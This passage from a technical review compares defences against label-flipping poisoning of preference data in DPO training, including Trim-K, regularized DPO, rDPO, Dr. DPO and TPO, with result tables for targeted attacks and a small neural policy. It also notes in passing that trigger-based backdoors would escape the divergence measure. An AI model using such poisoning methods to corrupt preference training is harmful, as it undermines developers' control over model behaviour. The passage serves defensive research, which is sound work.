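| Anthropic dialogue | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | 10% | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
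| | 20% | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| | 10% | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| | 20% | 0.049 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, every regularized defence ended up at least twice as far from the clean-trained policy as undefended DPO did, on all three datasets. At 10%, regularization left the distance about the same on Stanford Human Preferences and increased it on the other two. At 20% and 30%, it clearly reduced the distance. Trim-K without regularization was never visibly better than undefended DPO, and it was always worse at 20% and 30%.

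The small attacks were also weak. At 5%, the flips failed to match 67% to 70% of the gradient the attacker needed, compared with 10% to 17% at the largest budget. An attacker with a more modest target might achieve it with 5% of the labels, and a defence might then be worth the bias it introduces on clean data. The attacks also didn't use triggers, and a backdoor would barely change a divergence averaged over ordinary prompts.

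### The cost of a wrong K

The guarantee requires K to be at least the true number of flips. A developer rarely knows that number, so Yang and colleagues tested different values of K against a targeted attack that flipped 20% of the labels. At K = 0, Trim-K is plain DPO and its regularized version is regularized DPO.

| Dataset | Trim-K, K = 0 | Trim-K, K = 32% | Regularized, K = 0 | Regularized, K = 32% |
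|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.074 | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 0.082 | 0.110 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

The regularized version did better than undefended DPO at every K tested, even at K = 0, where it trims nothing. Increasing K to 32% reduced the divergence by a further 1% to 8%. Without regularization, trimming more pairs generally made the result worse.

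The researchers then chose K for each run by measuring the distance from the clean-trained policy on 500 held-out pairs. A real developer would not have that policy. For unregularized Trim-K, they chose K = 0 in eight of nine runs. Across all four trimming methods, only 15 of the 36 chosen values were at least 20%, the minimum for the guarantee to apply. The K that gives the best result can therefore be far below the minimum for the guarantee.

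### A small neural policy

In a neural network, flip impacts change during training, and the guarantee no longer applies. Yang and colleagues tested the methods on a network with one hidden layer of eight units. The network had 272 parameters and took frozen text representations as input. They computed the flip impacts once, before training on 6,000 pairs.

With 30% targeted flips, the pattern was the same as for log-linear policies. DPO had a divergence of 0.213, Trim-K 0.297, regularized DPO 0.141 and regularized Trim-K 0.115. At 5%, the regularized methods again had higher divergence than plain DPO, while unregularized Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K had slightly lower divergence.

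Recomputing the flip impacts every 500 steps reduced the divergence of regularized Trim-K from 0.115 to 0.106, but Trim-K without regularization barely improved. By the last update, the unregularized method was trimming 44% of the flipped pairs, up from 41% at the start. Nobody has shown that ranking pairs by flip impact would be useful in a large language model.

### TPO's tests on a language model

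The poisoning experiment in *TPO* used an actual language model, Llama 3.2 1B, though a small one. The researchers switched on only the part of TPO that allows for wrong labels, the penalty of ρ times any positive margin. Plain DPO always gains by making a margin larger, but with this penalty the loss for a pair is lowest at a margin of

log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

For the three tested values of ρ, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, these margins are 2.9, 2.2 and 1.4. When the margin is positive, TPO's gradient is the same as cDPO's with an assumed error rate of ρ. When the model ranks a pair opposite to its label, cDPO slightly reduces the pair's coefficient, but TPO does not.

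To create the preference pairs, a reward model scored eight short texts for each prompt by the emotions they expressed. The highest-scoring text became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected response. The researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or starting with the pairs that had the largest reward margins. They measured how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly.

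| Flips | Main results in *TPO* |
|---|---|
| Random | rDPO did best. TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. |
| Largest reward margins, low flip rates | Dr. DPO did well. |
| Largest reward margins, higher flip rates | TPO did best. |

All four methods became less accurate as the flip rate rose. The result for rDPO under random flips agrees with Yang and colleagues' result. It is also stronger than it looks, because rDPO's assumed error rate could not exceed 20% in this experiment, half the highest actual flip rate.

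The results for Dr. DPO are harder to reconcile. It did well against low rates of margin-based flips in *TPO*, but much worse than plain DPO when Yang and colleagues concentrated their flips on certain pairs. The flip rate probably explains part of the difference. Discounting contradicted labels helps as long as clean pairs still determine what the model learns first, which is more likely at 10% than at 30%. The attacks also differed, since flipping the pairs with the largest reward margins does not target a particular policy as BMP-A does. Finally, *TPO* tuned each robust method's settings on clean validation data, whereas the other comparison used one fixed setting for Dr. DPO.

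The choice of measure also matters because accuracy depends on how a model ranks each pair, not on the size of the margin. Doubling every margin leaves accuracy unchanged but moves the policy away from the clean-trained one. rDPO and Dr. DPO therefore lose no accuracy by strengthening correct preferences. No method gains accuracy merely by keeping margins small, so restraint like KLDPO's cannot by itself explain TPO's lead at high flip rates, where TPO must have ranked more test pairs correctly.

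The researchers suggest that the penalty on large margins prevents overconfidence, which fits the gradient coefficients. At ρ = 0.2, the coefficient of a flipped pair that the model has already fitted falls to zero at a margin of 1.4, while under plain DPO it would still be 0.2. As calculated earlier, the penalty also reduces the influence of clean pairs and raises the poison share while the model still contradicts the flips. The penalty may therefore help mainly once the model has begun to fit the flipped labels, which would be consistent with TPO's lead appearing only at the higher flip rates.
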